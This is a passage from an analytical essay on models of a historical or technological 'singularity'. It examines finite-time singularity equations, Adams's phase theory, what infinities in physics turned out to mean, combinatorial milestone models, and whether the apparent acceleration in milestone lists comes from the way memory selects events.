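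On a graph of σ against z, the pendulum alone traces a closed loop, a pure cycle, and its energy, γ|z|^(n+1)/(n+1) + σ²/2, stays constant. With the feedback added, the energy rises at the rate |σ|^(m+1), which is never negative, so each loop ends slightly outside where it began. The path therefore spirals outward from the balance point, where the population equals K and growth is zero.

Whether the swings also come faster depends on n. If n = 1, the restoring force is proportional to the distance from K, as in a small pendulum, and large swings take about as long as small ones. If n is above 1, the force is weak near K and strong far from it, so larger swings are quicker. With n = 3, a swing twice as wide takes half as long. Sornette and Ide justify n above 1 on the grounds that limits on population are hardly noticeable at first and then suddenly severe.

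Eventually the feedback overwhelms the restoring force, and the spiral ends as the growth rate runs off to infinity without another turn. In Sornette and Ide's plotted example, with n = 3 and m = 2.5, the system circles for 500 units of time and then reaches the singularity in under three. The population stays finite there because m is above 2. The runaway can also go downwards. *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, the longer version of the work, maps which starting points lead to explosive growth and which lead to collapse. Near the balance point, the two regions wind around each other so tightly that a tiny difference in the starting point determines the outcome.

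This mechanism produces accelerating cycles from a single pair of equations, but its spiral is only approximately logarithmic. The interval between swings shrinks as a power of the time left, and by their formulas that power is 1/3 for the plotted example. When the time left falls to an eighth, the interval only halves. A constant acceleration ratio requires a power of 1, which the equations approach only as n goes to infinity and m goes to 2. In that limit the restoring force acts like a wall, with no effect until the population reaches it.

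Sornette and Ide did not fit their equations to the population record, so the case for the equations is that they can produce the right kind of curve. Their predictions differ from those of Kapitza's equation in a way that could be tested in later centuries. Kapitza's equation predicts that the slowdown since 1970 will end in a steady population, whereas theirs predict that, if the slowdown comes from the restoring force, growth will turn negative and then rebound in a larger and quicker swing than the last.

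## What a singularity in an equation says about the world

A formula can divide by zero at a certain date without anything unusual happening in the world on that date. Writers on the singularity often assume that the world must end or be transformed when the formula breaks down. Most only imply this, by fitting a curve, finding the year in which it becomes infinite, and asking what will happen to humanity then. The American historian Henry Adams came closer than most to stating it, in an essay that set an end date for human thought.

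### Adams's phases of thought

Adams (1909), in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, started from the physicist Willard Gibbs's phase rule, which gives the conditions under which forms of a substance, such as ice, water and steam, can exist side by side. Adams treated thought as a substance that flows in a single phase until it reaches a critical point and changes abruptly into another. In his account, religious thought gave way to mechanical thought around 1600, in the age of Galileo, and electrical thought began around 1900, with radium and electromagnetism.

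Gibbs's rule doesn't include time, so it can't be used to predict how long a phase will last. Adams needed a separate law of acceleration and first tried gravity, using the comet of 1843, which passed around the sun in a few hours at about 350 miles a second. Gravity's acceleration was too slow to match the growth in the power available to society, which Adams reckoned had increased a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, or ten doublings in a century. Adams then took a "law of squares" from electricity. Under this law, each phase moves at the square of the previous phase's speed and lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. Adams calculated when the later phases would end if the mechanical phase ended in 1900, then gave the final date if it ran a century longer.

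| Phase | Length in years | Ends | Length if the mechanical phase ran to 2000 | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 | 1600 | 160,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 | 400 | 2000 |
| Electric | about 17 | 1917 | 20 | 2020 |
| Ethereal | about 4 | 1921 | 4.5 | about 2025 |

The "ethereal" phase is named after the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. Adams expected thought to reach the limit of its possibilities after this phase. Beyond the ether he put only space and then pure mathematics, "in which all motion, all relation, and all form, were merged". He explicitly described a merger of physics with mathematics, and he dated it to 1921. But the arithmetic does not break down in that year. The next phase would last two years, and Adams stopped at 1921 only because his list of phases had run out.

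If each later phase also lasts the square root of the one before, the next phases last 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 years. Their lengths approach one year, so their sum never converges and the series ends up close to a cycle with a period of a year. That period depends on the unit of time. In months, the mechanical phase lasts 3,600 and the electric phase lasts 60, which ends it in 1905. In centuries, the same rule extends the electric phase to 2073. A constant acceleration ratio avoids this problem because a ratio is the same in any unit.

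Physics did not support Adams either. He called the ether as undeniable as a granite rock, but Einstein had already published a theory of light in 1905 that did not require it.

Adams was less dogmatic about what would follow the end date, which was compatible with two outcomes. The current of thought might stop, in the long stationary period that John Stuart Mill had foreseen, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as water's change into steam.

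### Infinity, horizon and explosion

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term, including accelerating change, the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the midpoint of an S-curve. Another is progress that becomes infinite at a finite date, which Sandberg notes few people, if any, think plausible. The possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler, who expected an infinite amount of information at the final collapse of the universe.

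In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician John von Neumann may have been the first to apply the word to technology. Sandberg quotes von Neumann's colleague Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with him about progress "approaching some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Near an essential singularity, a function takes almost every possible value. If von Neumann meant the term strictly, he was referring to unpredictability more than to size.

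Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made unpredictability the main point of the technological singularity. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's own list, gives January 1983 as the idea's first appearance in print, in the magazine *Omni*. The better-known 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, describes the singularity as the point past which the world works so differently that people's existing models of it are useless. According to ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, Vinge compared this to the singularity at the edge of a black hole. Strictly, the singularity is inside the black hole, and the edge is the event horizon, the boundary from behind which no light escapes.

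A horizon differs from a singularity in that nothing becomes infinite there. Someone who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual on crossing its horizon. A horizon is a limit on what an outsider can see, so its position depends on the observer. Adams gave the example of an ape trying to foresee its future a hundred thousand years ago. The ape might have hoped to swim like a fish or fly like a bird, but it would not have felt the need for a mind.

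Ray Kurzweil starts with the mathematical meaning of a singularity and then shifts to the event horizon. Korotayev noticed this shift in the early pages of *The Singularity Is Near*, where Kurzweil correctly explains division by zero, with a diagram, and then switches to the astrophysicists' usage. Kurzweil does the same in the book's *Epilogue* (2005). He writes there that the Singularity "does not achieve infinite levels" of computation or anything else, and puts the capacity of the whole universe at about 10^90 calculations a second. He then compares the Singularity to an event horizon, arguing that brains limited to between 10^16 and 10^19 calculations a second can't imagine what a civilisation with 10^60 will think.

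Kurzweil tries to link the two meanings of "singularity." He argues that if intelligence could spread into other universes, it would eventually exceed any finite level, and that this is all one can claim for a function with a singularity. But exponential growth also exceeds any finite level eventually, and it has no singularity.

Kurzweil also expects a merger, but between people and their machines. Kurzweil's *celebrating*, a web page for the book's fifteenth anniversary, quotes the prediction that no distinction will remain between human and machine or between physical and virtual reality. This forecast about technology could come true without any formula breaking down.

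The intelligence explosion, the most influential meaning of "singularity" today, doesn't require anything to become infinite either. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would therefore start a chain of improvements. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses a broader term, recursive self-improvement, for AI that helps build better AI. The term covers cases where intelligence "explodes", as well as cases where progress only speeds up by some multiple or the gains soon fizzle out.

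Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, by the computer scientist Ed Felten, rejects a literal singularity because it would need doubling times that shrink to zero. Felten adds that almost nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano replied in a comment on the post that the population growth rate rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He is right about the past, as the population record up to the 1960s confirms. But he also expects growth to hit limits, so neither defends a literal infinity.

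### What became of infinities in physics

Physicists have met many equations whose solutions become infinite at a finite time, and in several cases they know what the real system does. The early picture of the atom had electrons circling a nucleus as planets circle the sun. Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, recalls that such an electron would give off radiation, lose energy and fall in. For hydrogen, the classical equations give a collapse after about 16 trillionths of a second and some 200,000 orbits, each faster than the last. The path is an inward spiral, though not a logarithmic one, and the orbital speed becomes infinite at the end.

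Hydrogen atoms don't collapse as predicted, because in quantum theory the electron has a lowest energy level, from which it can't fall any further. Nothing happens at the predicted moment, not even a milder event. Hut remarks that nobody thought of atoms as real singularities. The infinity was a sign that the theory that predicted it was wrong, and Hut thinks such signs only ever tell us that new knowledge is close.

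Other infinities do correspond to real events. When a tap drips, the neck of water above each drop thins until the equations of fluid flow give it zero width. PBS's *Are Singularities Real* uses the tap to show that such infinities come from applying a theory at distances where it no longer holds, since water consists of atoms and a thread can't be thinner than one. But the drop does fall, and the time the equations give for the break is exact for any practical purpose. The neck takes a few thousandths of a second to close from a width of a millimetre, and the equations hold until it is about a nanometre wide, a few trillionths of a second before it breaks.

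In both formulas, a length shrinks to zero as a power of the time left, the cube root for the electron's orbit and the two-thirds power for the neck of the drop. The formulas alone don't show that the drop breaks off but the atom doesn't collapse. That takes a theory of what happens at small scales, which a curve fitted to milestones lacks.

A phase transition, Adams's own example, falls in between. Physicists often study it in a simple model of a magnet, a square grid of atoms that each point up or down. If the grid is infinitely large, its heat capacity, the heat needed to warm it by a degree, becomes infinite at one temperature. In a finite grid the heat capacity comes from adding up a finite number of smooth terms, so it can't become infinite. Its graph has a rounded peak instead, which gets taller and narrower as the grid gets larger. A real magnet contains so many atoms that no thermometer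 could detect the rounding. The heat capacity becomes infinite only in the idealised grid, but a real magnet does lose its magnetism at the transition.

In practice, it matters how far the rounding spreads. Kapitza's constant τ, at 42 years, rounds off the population curve over a wide span, roughly as finite size rounds off the magnet's singularity. Population left the hyperbola about half a century before von Foerster's date. Rounding generally spreads further in systems with fewer parts, and society has far fewer parts than a magnet, while a milestone list has only twenty or thirty.

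Physicists haven't settled what happens at the centre of a black hole. General relativity predicts infinite density there, but PBS reports that most physicists expect a quantum theory of gravity to remove that infinity, as quantum theory removed the prediction that atoms collapse.

### Leaps that combine

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, supply some of the missing small-scale theory for milestones, then argue that the infinity is an effect of the mathematics. They start from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the adjacent possible, the set of things one could make next by combining what already exists. Three elements offer seven options, which are three single elements, three pairs and one triple. M elements offer 2^M − 1 options.

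Larger combinations are harder to bring off, so they let a combination of i elements succeed with weight q^i, where q is between 0 and 1 (α in the original). Adding up all the combinations gives

dM/dt = ν·[(1 + q)^M − 1] ≈ ν·e^(βM), with β = ln(1 + q)

where ν sets the time scale. Each new milestone multiplies the rate of the next by about 1 + q. Write ρ for the rate dM/dt, and the equation becomes

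dρ/dt = β·ρ²

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, and it gives the curve that Korotayev had fitted to the rate of leaps, with 1/β as the constant. The number of milestones grows only logarithmically, so it approaches infinity very slowly. With the value of β below, only about 34 milestones would fit between one year before the date and one second before it.

They fitted the curve to Modis's and Panov's lists:

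| List | β | q | Convergence date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 0.513 ± 0.007 | 0.670 ± 0.012 | 2058 ± 18 |
| Panov | 0.608 ± 0.002 | 0.837 ± 0.004 | 2016 ± 3 |

Bellina and colleagues interpret q as the share of possible combinations that succeed, and take the similar values as a sign that a similar process produced both lists. But it is unclear what it would mean to combine the Cambrian explosion with the invention of the wheel. Korotayev fitted the same curve to the same lists and got 2029 and 2027. His dates differ from theirs mostly because they force the curve through one late milestone and he doesn't.

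The singularity date of 2058 for Modis's list seems to result partly from a mistake. Modis counted years back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues read the same numbers as years before 2020, which puts the start of the Cold War in 1970 and the internet in 2015. Correcting this moves the singularity date to 2038.

### Steps instead of a smooth curve

Calculus assumes that time can be divided without limit. Milestones come one at a time, so Bellina and colleagues also write the model in steps of length Δt:

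ρ(next) = ρ + β·ρ²·Δt

M(next) = M + ρ·Δt

If Δt is a fixed length of time, each step adds a finite amount to a finite number, so the rate is finite at every date. The stepped version therefore still has values after t*, where the smooth version has none.

The table gives the number of leaps per year for both versions, each starting from a 45-year wait between leaps, with β = 0.513.

| Years after the start | Smooth curve | Steps of one year | Steps of ten years |
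|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.044 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.094 |
| 90 | no value (infinite at 87.7) | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| 100 | no value | more than 10^100 | 0.24 |
| 130 | no value | larger still | 22 |
| 140 | no value | larger still | 2,460 |

With one-year steps, the model passes a thousand leaps a year in year 95, only seven years after the smooth curve becomes infinite. With ten-year steps, it passes that rate some time after year 130. The stepped model stays finite, but its explosive growth would be just as impossible in practice. The date of the explosion depends on the length of the step, which the milestone lists don't determine.

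To forecast milestones, Bellina and colleagues use a different step, the wait until the next event. They get 2045 for the milestone after the internet and 2065 for the one after that. Because 2065 is later than 2058, they conclude that the idea of a singularity doesn't apply to the stepped model. But the stepped model still has a singularity. With Δt = 1/ρ, each event multiplies the rate by 1 + β, or 1.51, so the waits are 45, 30, 20, 13 years and so on, which add up to 133 years. Counted from 1970, the series converges on 2103, 45 years after 2058. With the dating slip corrected, it converges on 2083.

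The ratio of 1.51 is also well below the average of 2.1 in Modis's list. With a ratio of 2.1, the wait after the internet would be 21 years instead of 30.

Their work on American patents shows more clearly where infinities come from. An invention combines technologies, and the patent office gives each technology a code. The number of patents grows exponentially with the number of codes, as the combinatorial formula predicts, and by 2020 each new code went with about 821 new patents. But the number of codes increased at a steady pace until about 1980, so patents grew only exponentially in time, and even the smooth version of the formula has no singularity. Every product in the milestone model immediately becomes an ingredient for others, whereas new ingredients in the patent model appear at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of patents. A convergence date requires the milestone model's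 complete feedback, and a fit alone cannot show whether technology has it.

### What follows for a predicted date

Refitting the same kind of curve to newer data can move the date a long way. Bellina and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population from 1000 to 2020 and got a singularity in 2084, give or take 0.6 years. That was 64 years ahead, almost as far off as the 67 years von Foerster's fit had given in 1960. The small error measures how well the data determine the curve, assuming that the curve is right. There is reason to doubt that it is, since at today's population the fit gives growth of about 120 million people a year, while the actual increase averaged 75 million in 2020–23. Bellina and colleagues describe these two figures as agreeing, though they concede that a reliable singularity date is almost impossible to estimate.

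The milestone formula should also fail well before t*. If a leap takes ten years to spread, then on the fit to Modis's list the wait between leaps drops below that time about 19 years before t*. From then on each leap would begin before the last had finished spreading, and a count of separate leaps would stop meaning much. The ten-year figure is only an illustration, but some such limit must exist.

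Bellina and colleagues go further and argue that the date can't predict a slowdown, as Korotayev thinks it does, because the model contains nothing that would cause one. This is a fair point about their model but a weaker argument against treating singularities as warnings in general, which Sandberg defends. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, and physicists still use both. Sandberg argues that a singularity in a growth model probably means that the system will shift to another kind of growth, or that some factor the model leaves out will start to matter. Johansen and Sornette's change of regime is a version of this.

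Economists, by contrast, have often rejected any equation that leads to infinity. Sandberg cites work that models the growth of knowledge as dX/dt = g·X^φ and requires that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never start from nothing at a finite date in the past. Only φ = 1 meets both conditions, so growth has to be exactly exponential. Kurzweil tentatively ruled out the faster equations for a similar reason, because infinite information seemed unlikely. This argument runs in the opposite direction from the merger claim but shares its assumption that whatever the formula does at its limit must be true of the world. An equation can describe the next thirty years well even if its prediction of infinity is wrong.

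The warning does mean something in some models. Sandberg describes one by the physicist Geoffrey West and colleagues in which a city's output grows faster than its population. The equation heads for a singularity, but the city runs out of resources first and collapses unless an innovation resets the limits. Larger cities need the next innovation sooner, so the resets come ever faster. Each innovation has to arrive before the singularity date, though the model doesn't guarantee that it will.

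It is much harder to tell from the curve what the change will be. In a 1979 model by the political scientist Rein Taagepera, also in Sandberg's survey, population, technology and non-renewable resources affect one another. The model has three possible outcomes, all of which begin with the same hyperbolic growth, and no quantity ever becomes infinite. If resources run short first, the population levels off and probably declines. If recycling becomes important first, hyperbolic growth continues until it meets another limit. If the population becomes large while resources are still plentiful, growth becomes doubly exponential, which is extremely fast.

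## Is the acceleration in the record or in the choice of milestones?

Most singularity models assume that leaps have come faster and faster. For all but the last few thousand years, the evidence for this is a handful of milestone lists, all written in the period where their milestones are densest. Historians know recent centuries in more detail than distant ones and divide them more finely. If authors in every age did the same, the milestones in each list would cluster near its own present, and its convergence date would reflect only when it was written.

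Modis, who compiled one of the two lists that Korotayev analysed, asked in a 2012 book whether the crowding of milestones is "simply a matter of perception", in a passage he reprints in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison, or people a thousand years from now, would agree. The further back one looks, he wrote, the fewer events stand out in collective memory. That alone could make milestones seem to crowd toward the present, whatever century the list was compiled in.

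### How memory could make a hyperbola

Ernst Weber, a German physiologist, found in the 1830s that the smallest difference people can notice is a roughly fixed share of the quantity they are judging. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 needs about 20 extra grams to notice a change in a kilogram. Gustav Fechner concluded in 1860 that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. *Time in a Bottle* (2024) uses both laws to explain why the years seem to pass faster as people age.

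Suppose that the stimulus is the age of an event, x. Its felt distance is then

s = k·ln x

with k a constant, so the step from one year ago to two feels as long as the step from 1,000 years ago to 2,000. A chronicler who puts one milestone at each unit of felt distance will record them at a rate of

ds/dx = k/x

per year. This is the hyperbola that Korotayev fitted to both lists, with an exponent of exactly 1. Here x counts back from the chronicler's own present, so that present is the convergence date.

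Weber and Fechner studied sensations, but people don't perceive the Cambrian period through their senses. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the senses. His 2006 paper, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, first builds a list of milestones that converges on 2040. Measured in 80-year lifetimes, each milestone is half as far from that date as the one before.

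| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Farming |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing, Sumer and Egypt |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek democracy and science |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China, rise of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Guns, ocean voyages, Renaissance |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines |
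| 2 | 1880 | Electricity, combustion engines, germ theory |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

Schmidhuber allows each date an error of about 10%. Those margins cover nearly 30% of the period on a logarithmic scale, so someone choosing from three or four candidate events per row could usually find one that fits.

Schmidhuber also warns that he may be biased, since he was born in 1963, would like to witness the convergence, and can't expect to live long past 2040. He suggests that a historian in 1525 might have found a similar pattern in Western printing (about 1444), the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals had kept halving, history would have converged in 1540.

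Schmidhuber's explanation is that people, and societies through their history books, give each interval of the past as much memory as the preceding interval, which is twice as long. The period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period from four to eight. This gives the same hyperbola as Weber and Fechner's laws. He also mentions a steeper rule, in which the space for everything older than n years shrinks as 1/n. The milestone lists don't follow that rule, because 27 entries would then span only a 27-fold range of ages. The ages in Modis's original list span a factor of two billion.

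### Random dates on a log-log plot

Chaline's group tested its evolutionary series against random dates drawn evenly from calendar time. Testing the memory objection instead requires dates drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a milestone is as likely to fall between 10 and 100 years ago as between 1 billion and 10 billion years ago.

A random list comparable to Modis's has 27 dates, with the oldest fixed at 10 billion years ago, the newest at 5 years ago, and the other 25 drawn at random. The oldest date is 2 billion times as old as the newest, and the natural logarithm of 2 billion is 21.4. Dividing this by the 26 gaps gives an average gap of 0.82, so each date is on average e^0.82, or 2.3, times as old as the next. The intervals between dates shrink by the same average factor, give or take about 0.2 from one draw to another. In Modis's list the factor is 2.1.

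These random dates also give a straight line on a log-log plot. If one event happened x years ago and the next y years ago, the wait between them is

x − y = x·(1 − y/x)

The wait after an event of age x is always a fraction of x, since the next event must come before the present. In about seven random cases out of eight, that fraction is above a tenth. Because x ranges over nine powers of ten while the fraction mostly stays within one, the rate of leaps plotted against x on log scales lies close to a line with a slope of −1. The variance of ln x is about 38 and the variance of the scatter around the line is about 1.1, so R² is roughly 0.97 even without an underlying law.

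Korotayev's fit to Modis's list has an R² of 0.9989. The scatter, measured as variance, is about thirty times smaller than in the random draw, so Modis's milestones are much more evenly spaced than chance would make them. But authors tend to merge events that are close together and look for events to fill long gaps, rather than picking at random. The table shows how this affects R².

| How the 27 dates arise | R², approximately |
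|---|---|
| At random, evenly in log time | 0.97 |
| One random event from each of 27 equal slots of log time | 0.995 |
| The average of two random events from each slot | 0.999 |
| Modis's list, as Korotayev fitted it | 0.999 |

Modis averaged the dates of neighbouring events. The 2025 study, which covers only the period since people tamed fire, goes further. Modis put 128 events into a histogram whose bars cover geometrically longer periods further back, and used the peaks to date 14 "canonical" milestones. In a row of random bars, about one in three is taller than both its neighbours, so peaks would appear about every three bars even if the events fell at random. Because the bars are wider further back, the intervals between those peaks would shrink towards the present. The method could therefore produce much of the pattern by itself.

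A chart that measures time back from the present also has no natural end. Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) criticized Kurzweil's chart for stopping about 30 years before its publication, extended it to the previous month, and found that major inventions should by then have been about a week apart. At the average spacing, about seven more milestones would fit between 30 years and one month ago. Korotayev's version avoids this problem because it converges on 2029 instead of the present, so it gives only one or two leaps between 1975 and 2005.

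### What goes on the list

Lanier (2001), in *Postscript Re*, considered whether such trends come merely from connecting arbitrary milestones. The biologist PZ Myers gave the example of Kurzweil's chart, which counts mammals, primates and humans as innovations. The ancestors of cows went through similar branchings, so cows kept pace with us for the first few billion years of the chart. In round figures, animals are about 600 million years old, mammals 200 million, even-toed hoofed mammals 55 million, the family of cattle and antelopes 20 million, and cattle themselves a few million. These dates also get closer together toward the present, and one could draw up a similar series for almost any living species.

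Geologists have their own list of milestones, made for another purpose. They divide the past 539 million years into periods, mostly by changes in fossils. From the Cambrian to the Cretaceous, the periods last about 53, 42, 25, 60, 60, 47, 51, 56 and 79 million years. They show no acceleration over those 473 million years, and the Cretaceous is the longest. The three periods since then do get shorter, at 43, 20 and 2.6 million years, but the most recent isn't over.

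Panov's list has leaps at or near five of these boundaries, the starts of the Cambrian, Triassic, Palaeogene, Neogene and Quaternary, but omits the seven others between the Cambrian and the Palaeogene. With those seven put back, the intervals between leaps don't shrink until 66 million years ago. Geological rank doesn't fully explain the choice. The Triassic and the Palaeogene also begin eras, which rank above periods, but the Neogene and the Quaternary are only periods, like the Ordovician and the Devonian, which Panov omits.

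The Novosibirsk philosopher Oleg Trubitsyn (2023) finds similar problems in the human entries. His *Criticism of the justification of history acceleration with the help of synergetics* examines the work of Kapitza, Panov and Sergey Tsirel, Korotayev's co-author on long waves. (Synergetics is the study of systems that organise themselves.) Panov treats the start of the Middle Ages as a turning point for the whole planet, but the fall of the western Roman Empire and the rise of Islam had little effect on China, let alone the Americas, and the eastern empire lasted for centuries more. Trubitsyn also doubts that medieval economies were much more productive than ancient ones. Panov tried to make the date less European by spreading it over 400 to 630, which makes it vaguer but doesn't make the event global.

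Trubitsyn calls this outlook chronocentrism, the belief that one's own time is exceptional. He asks why the end of the Cold War should rank with the origin of life, and notes that Panov concedes that leaps are defined only by expert opinion. Trubitsyn also objects to how Panov extends the series back before life on Earth. The planet's early history was too short for the formula, so Panov accepts panspermia, the idea that life arrived from space. Trubitsyn sees this as adjusting the facts to fit the curve.

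Kapitza's epochs seem less arbitrary because each contains about the same number of human lives, 9 or 10 billion, but the equal numbers follow from his hyperbola and aren't a separate discovery. If population is C/x, the person-years lived while x shrinks by a factor of α come to C·ln α, whatever the starting date. With Kapitza's C of 186 billion and an α of 2.7, that is 185 billion person-years, or 7 to 9 billion lives of 20 to 25 years each. Trubitsyn replies that no one knows ancient populations well enough to tell 9 billion lives from 6 or 12 billion. Kapitza also starts the count with *Homo habilis*, so our own species appears only in the third epoch.

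Trubitsyn finds a paradox in Kapitza's model too. The model assumes that humanity is a single connected system, yet it works for the millennia when most societies had little contact and fails in the age of globalisation. Tsirel was more cautious than Kapitza or Panov. He accepted that life and society have tended to speed up, but thought that geological change has slowed and that separate civilisations accelerated and stagnated at different times before the modern era. Trubitsyn concludes that the idea of acceleration may be sound but needs better support.

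### Do independent lists answer the objection?

Korotayev was convinced because nearly the same curve fits both lists, although Modis and Panov had no sources in common. The lack of common sources rules out copying, but not a shared bias. Both men were physicists writing in the early 2000s. Russian and Western geologists also use the same periods, and archaeologists in both traditions divide the Stone Age into stages that get shorter towards the present.

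Akop Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, cites separate Australian, Russian and American calculations, by Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil, as independent evidence for a singularity around the middle of this century. Korotayev checked them and found that only Panov had calculated a date from the curve, and that date was 2004.

In an earlier Russian essay, *Середина XXI века* (2013), Nazaretyan argued that outside catastrophes couldn't explain any of the crises, including the extinction of the dinosaurs. He reasoned that the crises came as if on schedule, even though continental drift, volcanic eruptions and asteroid strikes did not. But if the schedule results from how people chose the milestones, it isn't evidence about causes, and the physical evidence for the asteroid is far stronger than the evidence for a schedule.

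Modis answers his own doubt by arguing that people are unlikely to forget the few greatest events in 700,000 years, and that his fits depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for much forgetting. The second point is fair, but the bias doesn't require anyone to forget. Modis's original list has separate entries for radio, the transistor and the internet, but combines Greek democracy and the Buddha in one. The new study's sources do little to remove this bias. Most of its 128 events come from four lists: Carl Sagan's, one by the biochemist Paul Boyer, one by Modis and a colleague, and one that ChatGPT produced and Modis checked and edited. ChatGPT learned history from what people have written, so its list is likely to share their emphasis.

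Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, concedes that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce a hyperbolic series, but argues that real acceleration is the main explanation for both lists. The best evidence for this is world population, which is independent of the lists and grew roughly hyperbolically until about 1970. Von Foerster's convergence date was also 67 years away when he calculated it, whereas a bias towards the present would have put it near 1960.

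Perception is also unlikely to explain all of the acceleration. If leaps had always come every 45 years, as at the end of Modis's list, there would have been about 90 million of them since life began, and nearly all would have escaped notice. For the human past, we also have objects that don't depend on anyone's memory. People made stone hand axes to much the same basic design for more than a million years, and archaeologists have found them in great numbers. Technology did speed up after that. But the lists can't show that it sped up by a constant ratio, or that the same law covers four billion years, because they would look much the same without such a law.

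### One list, several dates

If memory produces the pattern, the convergence date should fall close to the year the author compiled the list, whereas a law should produce the same date no matter who compiles the list or when. The table compares the dates researchers have obtained from such lists.

| List | Compiled | Who calculated the date | Convergence date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinchenko's | 2001 | Grinchenko | 1981 |
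| Panov's | 2003 | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov's | 2003 | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 |
| Panov's | 2003 | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Modis's | 2002 | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis's | 2002 | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 (2038 with corrected dates) |

Sergey Grinchenko, a Russian researcher, obtained the earliest date by a different method and interpreted the years after 1981 as a slowdown. Panov's list alone gives three dates spread over 23 years. The leaps are nearly the same each time, so the spread comes from the method, and the last few leaps affect the date most. Applying Panov's ratio of 2.67 to only his last two leaps (1950 and 1991) gives late 2015, which happens to be the middle of the range he proposed, 2000 to 2030. Trubitsyn remarks that 2015 passed without any sign of a break on the scale of the origin of farming, though Panov's range runs to 2030.

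The agreement among these dates doesn't favour either side, because the memory explanation also predicts dates within a few decades of 2002. The agreement impresses people because the dates are practically identical compared with four billion years. Panov's list and von Foerster's population curve both give 2027, but Korotayev says in a footnote that he wouldn't take the match too seriously, since a good deal of it is coincidence.

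Korotayev has also co-authored works that give very different dates for a technological singularity. In IQ.HSE's *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania*, he discusses a study he co-authored, according to which the singularity will come in 2106 and the world is already slowing down. In a 2025 article, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029, and of a singularity with it, close to one. The two works may use "singularity" in different senses, but the curves can't show which date is right.

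### What would settle it

All the lists in the table date from within two years of one another, so they can't show whether the convergence date depends on when a list was compiled. Older lists could help test this, but in 1909 Henry Adams calculated a convergence date of 1921 under one assumption and 2025 under another, so both sides can cite him.

In 725 the English monk Bede divided history into six ages. The first five lasted 1,656, 292, 942, 473 and 589 years, and the sixth had already run for more than 700. The ages don't get steadily shorter towards Bede's own time, which counts against the idea that every chronicler's list does. But Bede took the divisions and most of the dates from scripture, so they are weak evidence about the effect of memory. A better test would be to take the major turning points from world histories and encyclopaedias published in 1750, 1850 and 1900 and fit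 the same curve to each set. The fits would all put the singularity near 2030 if the acceleration follows a law, with larger errors for the earlier data, but would put it in the eighteenth, nineteenth and early twentieth centuries if the acceleration comes from a habit of remembering recent events better.

A rule written in advance would help with new lists of milestones. It might define a leap as a tenfold rise in energy use per person or a geological boundary of a given rank. People who didn't know the study's purpose would apply it to the evidence. Panov's and Modis's lists followed no such rule, and the geological periods show how much difference one can make.

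Counts are better still where they exist, because no one has to decide which events matter. Population is one, although its early values are estimates. Others might be the number of tool types in successive archaeological layers, or the number of fossil genera in successive rocks. Korotayev reports that he and his colleagues have found hyperbolic growth in biological evolution as well. But fossil counts have a bias that palaeontologists call the pull of the Recent. Scientists know living species far better than extinct ones, which makes young groups look more numerous.

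Forecasts can also test a list of milestones, provided that the author says beforehand what would count as a success. In 2022 Modis expected the next milestone around 2033 and named AI as one possible candidate. He now dates AI's arrival to 2023 and counts it as that milestone, ten years early. He expects the next one in 2050–2052 and suggests it could be advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. That range is so wide that something in it is almost certain to qualify.

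## One vertical curve, a series of steps, or an S-curve?

If long-run change has sped up, it could have done so in several ways. The growth rate may have climbed all along, as on a hyperbola. It may have stayed constant for thousands of years and jumped at a few transitions. Or the climb may be the lower half of an S-curve, or of several stacked S-curves. Milestone lists are a poor guide to the shape because the people who compile them choose the points, so the most careful attempts to find it use world output, the value of everything people produce in a year.

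### A hyperbola with random shocks

David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a hyperbola that leaves room for luck. He multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per head, which he set at $400 a year, about subsistence, for the earliest dates. Output rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The equation is, in simplified form,

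growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

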